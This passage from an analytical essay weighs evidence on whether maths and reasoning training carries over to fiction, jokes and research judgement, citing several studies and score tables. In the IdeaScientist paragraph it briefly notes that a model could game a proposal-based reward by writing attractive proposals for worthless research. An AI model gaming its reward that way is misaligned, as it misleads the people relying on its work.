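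However, only about 42% of the main results had a computer-checkable Lean proof, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would have errors, possibly serious ones.

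Even allowing for mistakes, the computer-checked proofs are strong evidence that models can produce something new. The complaints about the manuscripts also fit Wei's law. The same model apparently did well at producing proofs, which Lean can check for validity, but was less reliable at explaining them to readers, which Lean doesn't measure. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

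This suggests that the missing checker is a bigger obstacle for creative writing than the need for novelty, but mathematics and comedy require different kinds of novelty. A new theorem only has to be absent from earlier work, while a joke has to surprise the person hearing it. We also can't tell from a list of results how much of the model's ability came from training on checked answers. There is some evidence that this ability carries over to problems that are hard to check. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that experts usually have to review research-level proofs to establish whether they are correct. If most of the unchecked October results survive such reviews, the model's skill extends well beyond problems with an answer key.

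### From maths to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of carry-over in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of the same 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the type of prompt and the reward. Each copy was given mathematics problems, a mixture of mostly scientific questions, or open-ended chat requests. The reward was either an automatic check of the final answer or a reward model's score.

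In the table, MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to another model's, mostly on general requests.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, answer check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
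| Mixed questions, answer check | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mixed questions, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics alone carried over substantially to chat, producing 45% of the improvement that chat training did on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Extra training by itself doesn't explain these gains, because a copy of the model trained to imitate 5,000 chat conversations did worse than the base model on both tests.

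But the gains that carry over from training on checked answers to open-ended requests seem to level off. General-Reasoner, another team's model from the same base, was trained on 46 times as many checkable questions and still reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Replacing the answer check with the reward model on the mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points, probably because a correct answer to a mathematics problem leaves little to improve. Most of the improvement required both a reward model and practice on open-ended requests.

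Carry-over was much stronger in the other direction. Chat training never used a correct answer, yet it improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. A laboratory that wants a model to be good at both might lose little by including more open-ended work. However, Yin and colleagues tested only small models, and their open-ended tests covered general conversation, not jokes or novels. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the answers instead, all scores fell, but chat training still scored much higher.

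### From maths to fiction

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) tested creative writing by having an AI judge score stories out of 100. Models trained to reason about mathematics scored well below the best models trained in the paper, and Bhaskar, Ye and Chen conclude from this that such models write poorly. But their results also allow a fairer comparison between versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model.

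| Version | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 53.2 |
| Reward model on users' requests, answering directly | 50.7 |
| Reward model on users' requests, reasoning first | 54.0 |
| Imitation of Gemini's answers, then reward model, reasoning first | 65.7 |

Training on mathematics raised the writing score about as much as training with a reward meant for general requests. Much of this gain may be basic improvement, since a base model often fails to follow a request at all. The training recipes also differed, because other researchers trained the maths version. The last row shows that the score could still rise a lot, and the model made that further gain partly by imitating better answers.

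Another way to test carry-over is to switch a model's written reasoning on and off, as *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did with Qwen3-8B. Reasoning raised the model's score on problems from the 2025 AIME competition from 20.9% to 67.3%. Its score went from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench and from 71.9 to 72.2 on another writing test.

A nearly incoherent model got the highest WritingBench score in Jia and colleagues' study, so the benchmark may miss some improvements. Still, the difference is enormous, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation. Models working on mathematics often checked their answers and corrected their mistakes, which helped. When they wrote, they mostly planned and rarely checked or corrected their work. The habits that mathematics training rewards may not carry over unless the model also learns to recognise mistakes in a story.

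Reasoning training doesn't have to damage creative writing. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) reports that its training method largely preserved creative-writing scores and sometimes raised them. But *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's reasoning became steadily less varied during RLVR, in logic as well as wording, and the same could happen to its stories.

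### Getting the joke and telling it

Reasoning helps more clearly with understanding jokes than with writing them. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models explain cartoon captions. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A full explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word has two meanings here. Another model marked the explanations, and its marks matched those of human experts 92% of the time.

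DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8%, against 72.2% for V3, which doesn't reason first. R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning covered only technical subjects, did nearly as well as R1, so training on checkable work carried over to jokes. Deshpande and colleagues also found small gains in understanding humour after training models on word games.

More reasoning didn't always help. A little reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 80.4% to 83.6%, but allowing more lowered it. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), in which people scored the explanations, reasoning models based on R1 did worse than most non-reasoning models.

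Explaining a joke is an analytical task, and Narad and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the joke was funny. A reasoning model can do worse than an ordinary one at picking the funniest caption, as o3-mini did in the test by Kazemi and colleagues.

To test reasoning in joke writing, Ajayi and Mitra trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a teacher model's notes before each joke, as well as the joke itself. On their own set of prompts, with Llama as the judge, the version that wrote notes first ranked sixth among 15 models, while the matching version without notes ranked third. They call this the "explainer trap" because the extra reasoning seemed to make the model explain its jokes. The effect isn't universal, since after preference training the version with notes ranked one place higher than the one without when Qwen was the judge. The notes were about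 comedy, not mathematics, but the result makes it less likely that reasoning alone will produce better jokes.

None of these experiments had people compare a model's jokes or stories from before and after mathematics training. Until someone does that, any claim that the gains carry over to writing people enjoy is mostly a guess.

### Checking part of a story

A developer could make novel writing more verifiable without a program that can tell whether a novel is good. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a reply to the interview, argues that more tasks are verifiable than people think, because a developer can check their components and then how the components fit together. An AI judge could check a novel for characters who know things they haven't learned yet, or for a subplot that never ends.

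Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried something similar. They separated matters of taste from faults that a judge can find, such as repetition, factual errors and missed instructions. A writing model produced a draft, a judge model criticised it, and the writing model turned the criticism into its own reasoning before revising. They kept a revision only if the judge gave it a higher score, then trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of the resulting examples.

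Reinforcement learning then rewarded both the answer and the revisions. A revision earned +1 if the model found a real problem, suggested a suitable fix and made that fix in the final answer, and −1 otherwise. To discourage useful-looking revisions to bad writing, these points counted only when the final answer at least tied with a good reference answer.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
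|---|---|
| Original | 71.8 |
| Imitation of ordinary examples from another model | 78.8 |
| Imitation of drafts and revisions | 80.7 |
| Revisions, then reward for the answer | 82.2 |
| Revisions, then reward for the answer and the revisions | 83.8 |

Turning on the model's reasoning had added less than a point, while training it to revise added 12. But seven of those 12 points came from ordinary imitation, and an AI judge measured all of them. So the study is better evidence that models can learn to fix faults a judge recognises than that readers would enjoy the revised writing more.

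*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) avoids the need for a reward by starting with a text already known to be good and working out reasoning that could have led to it. A model can then learn from both the reasoning and the text. Someone has to choose the good texts, so the method uses human taste without having to define it.

Converting parts of a writing task into a form that can be checked may produce competent stories well before great ones. Progress also depends on AI labs deciding that better fiction is worth the effort, even though code earns them more.

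### Choosing the question

Analytical work also has parts that a program can't check, and progress on them could matter more to AI forecasts than progress on jokes. A program can test whether an experiment's code runs, but not whether the experiment was worth doing. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities.

The choice of a research question eventually gets feedback, because a good choice may lead to useful results. But that can take years, and it is hard to tell good judgement from luck. Research taste may also be difficult to write down. Spangher and colleagues' written criteria missed roughly the same share of what was predictable about papers' citations as about votes on Reddit stories.

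Slow progress on research judgement would limit how much AI could speed up a whole project. Suppose researchers spend 20% of their time choosing questions and deciding what results mean, and 80% on work that AI can learn to do through checkable practice. The figures are only an illustration. The overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.2 ÷ speed-up of judgement + 0.8 ÷ speed-up of other work)

| Speed-up of other work | Speed-up of judgement | Whole project |
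|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | None | 4.8 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 5.6 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Once the other work is ten times faster, doubling the speed of judgement helps more than another tenfold speedup in the rest. If judgement never improved, research could still go nearly five times as fast, which would be an enormous change. But forecasts of fully automated research based on mathematics and coding scores would probably be too early.

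Good judgement may be less necessary when attempts are cheap. OpenAI's model could try all 4,000 problems, so there was no need to predict which ones it could solve. Trying everything works less well when each attempt is an expensive experiment, such as training a large model. Someone also has to decide which results matter, and the October release left mathematicians with hundreds of manuscripts to read.

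Models may already be choosing some questions. Several mathematicians suggested to *Scientific American* that the model had posed some of the October problems itself, because they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of problems so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, a question can be new and answerable without being important.

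Developers are also trying to build rewards for this skill. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes AI agents trained to write research proposals, with a constructed reward used to score them. The trained agents earned higher rewards than the untrained ones while using 11% fewer tokens per proposal, so the gain didn't come from writing more. Giving the untrained agents more steps also raised their average reward, from 0.29 to 0.47. However, the reward is based on the proposals, so a model could learn to write attractive proposals for research that produces nothing useful.

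### Telling the forecasts apart

Comparing benchmark scores over time could be misleading. Once a model gets nearly every mathematics problem right, its score can't rise much further, so the gap between its mathematics and fiction scores would appear to shrink even if its fiction improved very slowly. Blind comparisons of its fiction with new work by trained writers would be a better measure.

To test whether mathematics training carries over to humour, a developer could save copies of a model throughout that training and then briefly train each copy in the same way to follow requests. If people preferred the later copies' jokes, that would be good evidence of carry-over, because the brief training they all shared couldn't explain the difference. If the later copies were better only at explaining jokes, the carry-over would be limited to understanding.

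If progress in humour and creative writing depends on turning readers' judgements into rewards, AI should improve at cartoon captions sooner than at novels, because votes on captions are much easier to collect. Readers whose votes weren't used to build the reward should also see the improvement. If captions and novels improved together while laboratories trained only on mathematics and code, the better explanation would be that skills from that training carry over to writing.

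A lasting gap is harder to establish, since a lack of progress could just mean that nobody tried. The best evidence would be several generations of models that kept improving at checkable tasks but not at fiction, despite serious, well-funded attempts to build rewards for good fiction.

A laboratory could test research judgement by asking its scientists and a model to propose equal numbers of questions, then spending the same amount investigating each one. Experts could rate the findings a year or two later without knowing who had chosen each question. If the model's questions led to findings as valuable as the scientists', the case for expecting fully automated research would be much stronger.
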